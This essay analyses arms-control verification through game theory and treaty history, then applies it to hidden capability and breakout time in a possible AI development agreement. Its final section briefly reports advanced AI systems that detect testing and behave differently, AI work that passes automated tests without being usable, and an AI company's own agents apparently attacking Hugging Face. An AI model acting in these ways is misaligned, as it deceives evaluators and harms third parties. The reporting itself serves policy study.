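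Somebody must also be willing to respond when cheating is detected, a problem the American strategist Fred Iklé raised in his 1961 article *After Detection—What?* In March 1935, for example, Germany openly announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Britain protested, but three months later it signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger fleet than the treaty allowed. Only certain detection will deter a state that faces no penalty beyond giving up what it has built, and no amount of detection will deter one that can keep it.

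A may hesitate to punish B for cheating because ending the agreement hurts A as well. In Coe and Vaynman's proofs, A can deter B only with a punishment that A would want to carry out after catching B.

### False alarms

Evidence can also point to a breach that never happened. During negotiations over a ban on nuclear tests, seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans and the British wanted to inspect doubtful sites. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) lists imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the uncertainties that complicate efforts to slow an arms race.

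The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in 1984. The members of a cartel agree to produce less to keep prices high, but each member sees only the market price. A low price may mean that somebody has cheated or that customers are buying less. Green and Porter showed that the cartel can survive if its members compete freely for a fixed time whenever the price falls low enough, then return to the agreement. The political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke applied this kind of reasoning to arms control. Fearon lists their 1990 book among works that model an arms race as a repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating today but both gain more if cooperation lasts.

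Suppose an agreement is worth 10 more per year to each state than an arms race, and B could gain another 8 by cheating for a year. The evidence A receives each year is of three kinds.

| Evidence | Chance if B complies | Chance if B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Doubtful | 15 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Strong | 5 per cent | 40 per cent |

If A responds only to strong evidence, an honest B sets off a false alarm once in 20 years on average. Suppose each alarm leads to three years of arms racing, after which both states return to the agreement. The agreement is then in force for 20 years out of every 23, so an average year is worth about 8.7 to B, and B loses about 26 in a three-year lapse. Cheating raises the chance of a lapse by 35 percentage points, so B loses about 9 on average by cheating and gains only 8. B therefore complies, but it would cheat if lapses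 lasted only two years.

If A responds to doubtful evidence as well, it catches 80 per cent of breaches instead of 40, and a two-year lapse deters B. But an honest B now sets off a false alarm every five years, so the states spend two years out of every seven, or 29 per cent of the time, in an arms race. When A waits for strong evidence, they spend 13 per cent of the time in one. A does better here if it ignores doubtful evidence and responds more severely to strong evidence, even though it would miss three breaches in five.

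But if B could finish a decisive weapon within the year, a long arms race afterwards would no longer be much of a punishment, so A must catch enough breaches in time. If A needs to catch 60 per cent of them, it must act on weaker evidence too and accept a false alarm one year in five.

Every lapse in this example punishes an innocent state. A can even work out that B is innocent, since B has no reason to cheat. But if A therefore ignored evidence of cheating, B would have a reason to cheat the next time. The scheme is weak because both states would gain by skipping the punishment, and if B expects A to skip it, the threat will not deter cheating. A lapse may also be harder to end than a price war, because states keep the weapons they build during it.

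The members of a cartel also all see the same price, whereas a government may be the only one with access to its satellite pictures and spies' reports. If A wrongly accuses B of cheating on the basis of such evidence, B cannot tell whether A has made an honest mistake or wants an excuse to leave the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's model avoids these difficulties by assuming that both states see the same evidence and that it never gives false alarms. They say that a modest chance of false alarms would not change their results much, but that agreements become harder to sustain as the chance grows.

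### How better verification changes behaviour

Inspections take money and effort, so a state that expects its partner to comply is tempted to skip them. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) examines how states behave when verification is imperfect and no outside authority enforces the agreement. It finds several "paradoxes of information", including that states use verification technology less often as it improves.

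For example, suppose A can find a breach only by inspecting, which costs it 2, and that catching B is worth 20 to A. A must catch 30 per cent of breaches to deter B. As in the earlier examples of secret arming, neither state can be predictable in equilibrium. If an inspection finds 60 per cent of breaches, A inspects half the time and B cheats about 17 per cent of the time. If it finds 90 per cent, A inspects a third of the time and B cheats about 11 per cent of the time.

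If the penalty for cheating is harsher, a lower chance of detection is enough to deter B, so A inspects less often and B cheats as much as before. B's rate of cheating doesn't change because it settles at the level where an inspection is just worth its cost to A. A treaty can avoid this by fixing the number of inspections in advance, so that A cannot save money by skipping them.

Better verification can also make each piece of evidence harder to interpret. When a reliable system reports something suspicious, the inspecting state has more reason to trust the report but also more reason to doubt that its partner would have risked cheating. O'Neill (1991) makes this point in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* and argues that a more ambiguous system may deter violations better and produce fewer false alarms, although American officials wanted unambiguous evidence about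 Soviet compliance.

Judging monitoring systems by how often their alarms prove correct can lead a politician to choose the worse one. Suppose a poor system catches half of all breaches, gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of honest years, and deters B so weakly that it cheats in 40 per cent of years. This system's alarms are right 77 per cent of the time. A better system catches 90 per cent of breaches, gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, and reduces cheating to 3 per cent of years, but its alarms are right 36 per cent of the time.

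### Enough openness, but not too much

All these calculations take the quality of monitoring as given. Coe and Vaynman ask why B does not let A see more, since both states would gain from an agreement that A could trust.

In each period of their model, B can invest secretly in weapons at a cost k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then sees that B has the weapon. If it fails, A notices the attempt with probability τ. Let S be everything the agreement saves the two states by avoiding arming and conflict, and let N be how much better off B is with the weapon than it would be if A caught and punished it, both valued from today. A can deter B if

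[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λN − k.

The right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating for one period. The left side is the most that A can take away from B, multiplied by the chance that A detects the cheating. A state that could arm quickly has a high λ, so the model allows for latent capability, but it assumes that both states know λ and that only compliance is hidden.

The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If A's own satellites and spies meet it, the states can make an agreement without inspections. Otherwise, B has to open its territory or report on its activities.

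If opening up revealed only whether B was complying, an agreement would always be possible, even if B could arm very quickly and A could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of a breach at once and be in the same military position as if there had never been an agreement, and both states would have saved money in the meantime. Difficulty in observing compliance is therefore not enough by itself to prevent an agreement. This result is less certain when the agreement also stops A's own weapons work. In the version of the model where both sides can arm, a state that detects cheating can resume investing immediately, but a real government may need months to reassemble its engineers and restart its factories.

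Inspectors see more than compliance. For example, an inspector checking a base for banned missiles also learns how well the base is defended. This creates a security requirement: monitoring must not make it so much easier for A to attack B, or to win an arms race against it, that A would rather do either than keep the agreement.

Suppose two states could share 100 in peace, while a conflict would be worth 50 to A and 30 to B. B can always end inspections and face a conflict, so it will not accept less than 30, and A cannot get more than 70 from any agreement. A must catch 70 per cent of breaches to deter B, but its own intelligence catches only 20 per cent, so inspections must add 50 percentage points. If each 10 points of extra detection also make a conflict worth 2 more to A, those 50 points raise its value from 50 to 60, and an agreement is possible. If each 10 points make it worth 5 more,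 inspections can add no more than 40 points before A prefers to attack. B can then safely allow only 60 per cent detection, which is less than A needs, so no agreement is possible.

In general, no agreement is possible when A needs more monitoring to be assured of B's compliance than B can safely permit. The full model also includes what B could gain by arming after it had ended the monitoring. B's compliance stays hidden because A cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns, which is a commitment problem.

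Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between the two requirements to be mild when a weapon is large, slow to build and made in places that hold few other secrets. A neutral inspector who reported only whether B was complying could in theory remove the conflict. But B would have to believe that the inspector was not working for A, and Iraq had good reason to doubt this about its inspectors.

### Warships, armies and missiles

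Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the great powers between the two world wars, among other cases. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. Inspections were unnecessary because battleships took years to build, in plain view of spies and journalists. American officials thought battleships were easy to count and hard to hide.

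Limits on armies and air forces were harder to enforce, because conscription could expand an army quickly and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after 1919 and even the French admitted that the supervision had worked. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement, and Britain refused. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerously low level, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The Americans feared that inspections would show Japan how weakly they had defended the Philippines.

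Britain wanted to hide its weakness, so private information about capability stood in the way of an agreement about compliance. The case does not quite fit the model, because ministers worried that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it, not that France would use the information to attack. Internal British papers show that ministers did have this fear, but they cannot show that a general agreement would have followed without it. Germany was demanding equal treatment at the same time, and it walked out of the disarmament conference in October 1933.

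The Cold War offers better evidence because the two superpowers negotiated repeatedly over similar weapons. As early as 1951 the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. It tried to work out which side would gain more from what inspectors happened to see.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the number of missiles and asked for extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they would not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. In 1972 the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, without inspectors. By then the United States had satellites that could count missile silos and submarines, so the agreement limited those rather than the missiles themselves.

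The American and Soviet governments both changed their minds about inspections while negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The missiles were small and mobile enough to escape satellites, so a ban needed inspections. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that the Soviets would have the same right in the United States. Critics in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

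Another difficulty was that one Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. American engineers solved this with an X-ray scanner at the factory gate that measured the part of the missile where the two types differed, without revealing the rest of the design. Soviet leaders also came to suspect that their generals were hiding disorder rather than military secrets. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about forces in Europe, the chief of the General Staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", and the politicians overruled him. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

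This is the strongest evidence for the theory, because the missiles stayed the same while the expected danger from inspections fell, and an agreement followed. But other things also changed, including the Soviet leadership. The 1964 case is weaker because the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have left it behind even without inspections. Relying on either side's public statements is also risky. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article notes that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it was confident the Soviets would refuse and be blamed.

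Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The obstacle was therefore important wherever it prevented an agreement, but we can't infer from this share how many of the missing agreements the states would have signed without it.

### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe extend the argument by asking which technologies cause the most trouble for arms agreements. They think two features matter. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much an inspector would see beyond what the agreement covers. They sort 24 technologies into 29 cases, since a few changed category over time.

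| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with few or restricted inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons and drones |

Nuclear technology shows why governments accept inspections more easily when a technology has few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons needs inspectors inside the plants. Governments accepted this because the inspectors would learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry, but they raised no wider military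 objection. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow check that West Germany was not building a bomb. Inspectors would learn something about the country's ability to build one, but West Germany had less to fear from revealing this than from leaving the Soviets to guess.

Advances in space technology made arms agreements harder to verify. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. They did not require inspections, because American intelligence was confident that it could recognise a bomb in space. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the armed forces of both countries depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could find no way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan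 administration told Congress that a full ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections strict enough to help might reveal too much.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the missile negotiations in the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles themselves mattered more, because the Soviets had begun to put them in underground silos while their space rockets still stood on open launch pads. American analysts could easily tell the two apart in a 1971 intelligence estimate, but not in earlier ones. The explanations are compatible, since clear satellite images are of little use if missiles and space rockets look the same.

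The classification fits the record well, but it allows for both success and failure where only one of the two features causes difficulty, so those cases cannot count strongly against it. Its clearest prediction, that the "dead zone" will produce no agreements, rests on only five cases. One of these is biotechnology, where states did sign a convention banning biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count this in their favour because the convention has no effective verification. That is reasonable, though a critic could reply that states were willing to sign without verification. The cases in which one technology changed category are more persuasive, because the same rivals reached agreements under one set of conditions and failed to under the other.

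In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the "dead zone" as well. For such technologies, they suggested limiting how states use a capability instead of whether they may have it. These limits need much less inspection, but a breach is discovered only after the damage is done.

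## What part hidden capability played in treaties that ended

The Biological Weapons Convention has remained in force despite the largest known secret breach of an arms agreement. The convention, which came into force in March 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but gives them no right to inspect one another. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign. At about the same time it began to expand its biological weapons programme, and it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

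In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials concluded that the germs had escaped from a military laboratory, and by 1984 the United States was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

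A breach that stays secret cannot end a treaty, because the other members know of no reason to leave. The cheating government benefits from everyone else's restraint and will usually stay at least until its weapons are ready. Secrecy therefore explains why the convention survived its first four years, but not why the United States stayed after it had suspicions, then a defector's account and finally a confession. The better explanation is that leaving would have gained it nothing. It had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons. Leaving would have freed it to build weapons it did not want and weakened its case against the Soviet programme.

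The confession did not lead to inspections either. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have introduced them, arguing that inspections would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats.

### A suspicion that ended an agreement

The United States responded very differently when it suspected North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon that could supply plutonium for bombs, and international inspectors monitored the shutdown. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two power reactors less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The former official Susan Koch said that American threats of military action led North Korea to sign. She was speaking at a symposium recorded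 in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), where most speakers were sceptical of arms control.

The inspectors could confirm the plutonium freeze, but a state can also build a bomb from enriched uranium, and an enrichment plant is much easier to hide than a reactor. In the late 1990s North Korea obtained enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American officials confronted the North Koreans in Pyongyang in early October 2002, and on 16 October the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea later denied making the admission. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear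 weapons.

American intelligence agencies were much surer that North Korea had bought equipment for enriching uranium than that it could soon use it. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for at least two bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In 2007 an intelligence official told senators that the agencies had high confidence in the purchases but only moderate confidence that a production-scale programme existed. In November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that it said held 2,000 working centrifuges. The agencies had been right about the programme's aim, but nobody outside North Korea knows whether the CIA's 2002 forecast of when the plant would be ready was right.

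North Korea had private information about what it had bought and where it kept it. It probably knew much less about how long an enrichment plant would take to work, since it had never built one, so part of the uncertainty about its breakout time was shared. The plutonium route was far easier to judge, because North Korea had about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, with enough plutonium for several bombs after only months of processing. The United States gave up its protection against this quick and well-understood danger when it let the agreement collapse over enrichment, which was slower and less certain. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, almost certainly with plutonium.

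Critics argued that the United States should have kept the freeze and negotiated over uranium separately. Supporters of the decision replied that giving North Korea the agreed benefits for keeping half of the bargain would reward cheating. The uranium work violated the Agreed Framework, which committed North Korea to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment.

The 1994 Agreed Framework had survived an earlier suspicion of hidden capability. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear site in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. The Clinton administration negotiated a visit, and in May 1999 American inspectors found the tunnels empty. By 2002 the Bush administration was in office, and some of its members had always disliked the agreement. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, later wrote that the intelligence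 about North Korea's uranium enrichment gave him the hammer he had wanted for breaking it. North Korea also had reasons for discontent, since builders had only just poured the first concrete for reactors due in 2003. Uncertainty about hidden capability started the final crisis, but neither government had much desire to save the agreement.

### A breach that the Americans already knew about

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia first tested a banned cruise missile in 2008, according to Christopher Ford, another former official who spoke at the symposium, and the United States learned of this not long afterwards. The Obama administration did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014. Russia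 had begun to deploy the missile by early 2017, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

Russia's secret was about compliance, since nobody doubted that it could build such a missile. In November 2018 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how he thought Russia had hidden the breach. He said it first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile, and then fired it from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Neither kind of test looked like a violation unless an observer knew that both used the same missile.

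Russia denied the charge and said that the missile, the 9M729, could fly only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by placing missile defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile container to foreign officers, but the Americans did not attend. Former officials and arms control advocates criticised the US administration for not taking up a Russian offer of inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Although a proper inspection might have helped, the display could not have settled the dispute, because a missile's range depends on its engine and fuel, which an observer cannot judge from outside.

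Ford says that Britain, France and Germany were slow to accept the American finding of a Russian violation because they feared that agreeing would end the INF Treaty. All the NATO allies backed the finding in December 2018. By then the American defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had called Russia's conduct a "blatant violation", and the administration had announced on 20 October that it intended to leave the treaty (Micallef 2018, *Is US Withdrawal from INF Treaty the End of Arms Control?*).

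Ford gives Russian cheating as the reason the United States left, and leaving would have been much harder to justify without it. But the breach does not explain the timing, because Obama had known about it and stayed in the treaty. The United States left once it also wanted the banned missiles. When President Trump announced his decision, he also complained about China, which was not bound by the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that would have violated it.

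### Leaving without an accusation

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which tightly restricted defences against long-range missiles, had also survived Soviet cheating. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviets insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Koch says they had expected the Americans to see it but not to demand its removal.

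The United States made only some arms agreements depend on the radar. It warned that it could conclude no new agreements on long-range weapons or on defence and space until the Soviets corrected the violation (New Paradigms Forum, *Russian Arms Control Compliance*), but it signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, use this to argue that past cheating need not prevent new agreements.

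On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He did not accuse Russia of violating it. He said that the treaty hindered the development of defences against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the government's formal note invoked the clause that let a party leave if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia was complying.

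Uncertainty about capability still mattered, but it concerned countries outside the treaty. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, later Bush's defence secretary, warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to, and that the Americans might not learn of the decision for several of those years. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. Russia could not have removed this worry by opening its own sites. Perkovich also points to another motive, an old American hope that defences could come to dominate missile attack.

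| Agreement | The secret | Who knew, and when it came out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | A huge Soviet weapons programme | Soviet leaders knew; suspicion from 1979, defector in 1989, admission in 1992 | Still in force |
| Agreed Framework | North Korean uranium enrichment | North Korea knew what it had bought; American accusation in 2002, plant shown in 2010 | Collapsed within months of the accusation |
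| INF Treaty | The range of a Russian cruise missile | Russia knew; the United States found out after the 2008 tests and accused it in 2014 | United States left in 2019, citing the breach |
| ABM Treaty | None when it ended | The Krasnoyarsk radar had come to light in 1983 | United States left in 2002 to build defences |

Three of the four agreements ended. Only one breakdown, that of the Agreed Framework, began with uncertainty about a party's hidden capability, and that uncertainty led to collapse only because the two governments did not try to settle it as they had at Kumchang-ri. A breach that the United States considered proven helped to end the INF Treaty after a long delay. The ABM Treaty ended because American interests had changed.

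### The end of limits on American and Russian arsenals

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also broke down publicly. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát* reports, and provided for inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, including data exchanges, but said it would respect the limits. The State Department later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, and said it could no longer be sure.

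The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without either country withdrawing over this doubt. Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, the United States was not interested because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own. Ford had made much the same case from the American side in September 2025, arguing that deterring Russia and China together would take more weapons. The explanation is more credible because it comes from both sides, though each blames the other for the result.

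Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Any such deal led to nothing lasting. According to the Russian newspaper, by the autumn the two countries had no formal limits, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement. On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The United States wants any new agreement to include China, which has refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller.

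In this case, uncertainty was a result of losing monitoring, not its cause. Inspectors used to check how many warheads each missile carried, which satellites cannot show. Each government now has private information about how many extra warheads it has loaded, which could make a future agreement harder to negotiate.

### Evidence from larger sets of cases

Few researchers have counted the reasons arms agreements end, and the available studies measure different things. The National Institute's earlier study, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021), examined four violations: Germany after 1919, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. Only the radar dispute ended well. Koch's summary emphasises that in the other three cases the violator generally had more at stake than the governments trying to stop it. She accepts that the sample is skewed, because the study chose cases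 of cheating. It can show how governments respond to cheating but not how often cheating destroys an agreement.

Lippert's *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* covers 22 agreements since 1919 and classes 13 as successful, five as partly successful and four as failures. The scores depend on how long an agreement lasted and whether its members went to war, not on whether anyone cheated. The four failures are the London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the 1940 peace between Finland and the Soviet Union, and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. None of them ended because a secret breach was discovered. Japan walked out of the London talks in 1936, Hitler renounced the Anglo-German agreement in a speech in 1939, and war ended the other two.

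Lippert finds that agreements between rival great powers are more likely to fail when they set national limits on weapons. One proposed reason is that the balance of power shifts while the limits stay fixed, so a state may want to leave even if everyone complies. Perkovich notes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them, as it did from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran although Iran was complying. He suggests that cheating is less risky for governments without opposition parties or a free press. The same change in interests may therefore lead one state to cheat secretly and another to withdraw openly.

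When cheating is discovered, its effect depends on the other members. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), concludes that settling disputes under the ABM, START and INF treaties often depended more on politics than on technical evidence, and mainly on how committed the parties were to arms control. Cheating may also spread. Kaplow (2014) found, using data on violations of nuclear nonproliferation rules, that states are more likely to cheat when they see that others have. Egel and Vaynman point out, however, that North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not start a rush for nuclear weapons. Both can be true, since a higher risk of cheating may still be small.

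*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems that states have widely used, including those of the INF Treaty and New START, while weaker earlier systems missed some major violations. The strongest systems could also have missed breaches that nobody ever discovered.

Signed treaties are also a misleading sample, since states rarely sign the agreements that are hardest to verify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals could make 100 agreements, half of them easy to verify and half hard, and that they sign 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. One side secretly breaks 4 of the signed easy agreements and 5 of the hard ones. The other side discovers 3 of the 4 breaches of easy agreements but only 1 of the 5 breaches of hard ones.

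A historian would then find 50 agreements and four known breaches, a rate of 8 per cent. There would really have been nine breaches, or 18 per cent, but five of them could not have ended an agreement because nobody found them. If the rivals had signed all 100 agreements, 30 would have been breached. The historian could correctly report that secret cheating seldom ended a treaty, even though fear of it had prevented most of the hard agreements from being signed.

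## What is hidden about a state's AI breakout time

Nuclear breakout time is fairly easy to define. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American officials wanted Iran to need at least a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Analysts could calculate this time from Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock.

An agreement to stop developing frontier AI has no such obvious target. A state might break out by building a model slightly more capable than the agreement allows, which could take weeks. It might instead have to match the leader's best system, as in Gan's scenario, or gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting ability to get its way against every rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that AI could ever provide such an advantage, so the breakout time might be infinite.

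Breakout time also depends on where the state starts and which chips it uses. Suppose that getting from the best published model to the banned capability takes 1.2 million chip-months of work, or 100,000 chips running for a year. Inspectors know about most of B's chips and would notice if B misused them, but B has hidden another 40,000. With the hidden chips alone, B needs 30 months. If it also has a secret training method that halves the work, it needs 15 months. With both that method and an unreleased model that is already a third of the way to the banned capability, it needs 10 months.

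If A guessed the number of B's hidden chips but knew nothing else, it would overestimate B's breakout time by a factor of three. If A needs three months to respond, it would think it had 27 months before it had to start, when it had seven. B may also be wrong about its own breakout time. If the work turns out to take 2.4 million chip-months, B needs 20 months, and B may have had no way of knowing this.

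### Chips

Satellites can show large data centres, and sales records give some idea of how many chips a country has bought. Neither shows what the chips are doing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a tamper-resistant processor inside each AI chip that could prove how the chip's owner has used it. They accept that a state could get around this by making chips in secret, stockpiling older ones or sabotaging production of the processors.

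To catch sabotage, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices. Inspectors would then have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance is about 10 per cent for 100 devices and 95 per cent for 3,000. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to miss a small hidden stock than a large one. Aarne and Petrie think that small stocks would probably not matter, because the most powerful models need so many chips. That becomes less true as training methods improve.

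The case of the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how little outsiders may know about a developer's chips. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips designed to comply with earlier American export rules. The next month Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of a more advanced type, which those rules barred from China, but he published no evidence. Both claims could have been true, since a company need not use all its chips to train one model.

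### Algorithms and unreleased models

A better training method takes up no space and needs no factory. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If research continued at that pace through a two-year pause in training, the computing power needed would fall to an eighth of its original level, or to less than a third at the slowest rate in that range and about a twenty-eighth at the fastest.

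B knows which methods it has kept secret, but neither state knows how quickly methods will improve. An agreement that stopped large training runs but let research continue would therefore make both states less sure of their breakout times each year.

A company also knows about its own models before anyone else does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months the public did not know how far the company had got. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats the gap between companies' internal and public systems as a basic feature of AI competition. It cites a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally.

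Even the developer may not know what its model can do. In 2025 METR had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real programming tasks. Automatic tests passed 38 per cent of its attempts, but when METR's staff reviewed work that had passed, they found none that a project could have used without changes. Newer models are far more capable, but the result still shows that the same model can look competent or useless depending on how it is scored. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

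A developer may also be slow to find out what its systems have done. OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the week before, according to its technical report on the incident. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

A government may not know everything its AI companies know. Patell and Guest point out that American companies currently have more ability and motivation to develop powerful AI than the American government does. Foreign governments may ignore the difference between the companies and the state. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. An American official who truthfully denied knowing about a secret model might therefore have trouble being believed.

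### Copied weights and automated research

A state that steals the leader's model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, needs almost no time to catch up with that model. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to break into only one device to extract a model. The victim may not know about the theft, so it can badly overestimate its lead.

Published model weights give every state the same known minimum starting point. Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best private ones depend on the measure. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in November 2024 and, using a different measure, at about three months in October 2025. Some of the decrease may reflect real progress by the developers of open models.

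Automated research, in which AI systems do part of the work of improving AI, could shorten breakout time most of all. If it tripled the speed of the work, B's breakout time would fall from ten months to just over three. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next, and they note that sceptics expect chips, factories and institutions to slow it down.

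People may misjudge this effect even in their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 per cent faster. The tools made them 19 per cent slower, and afterwards the programmers still believed they had worked 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date, but the misjudgement matters more here, because a government that relied on its scientists' impressions could be wrong about its own breakout time in either direction.

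| Part of breakout time | What only the state itself may know | What nobody may know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many it has hidden and what the others are doing | How many the banned capability requires |
| Algorithms | Which methods it has kept secret | How fast methods will improve |
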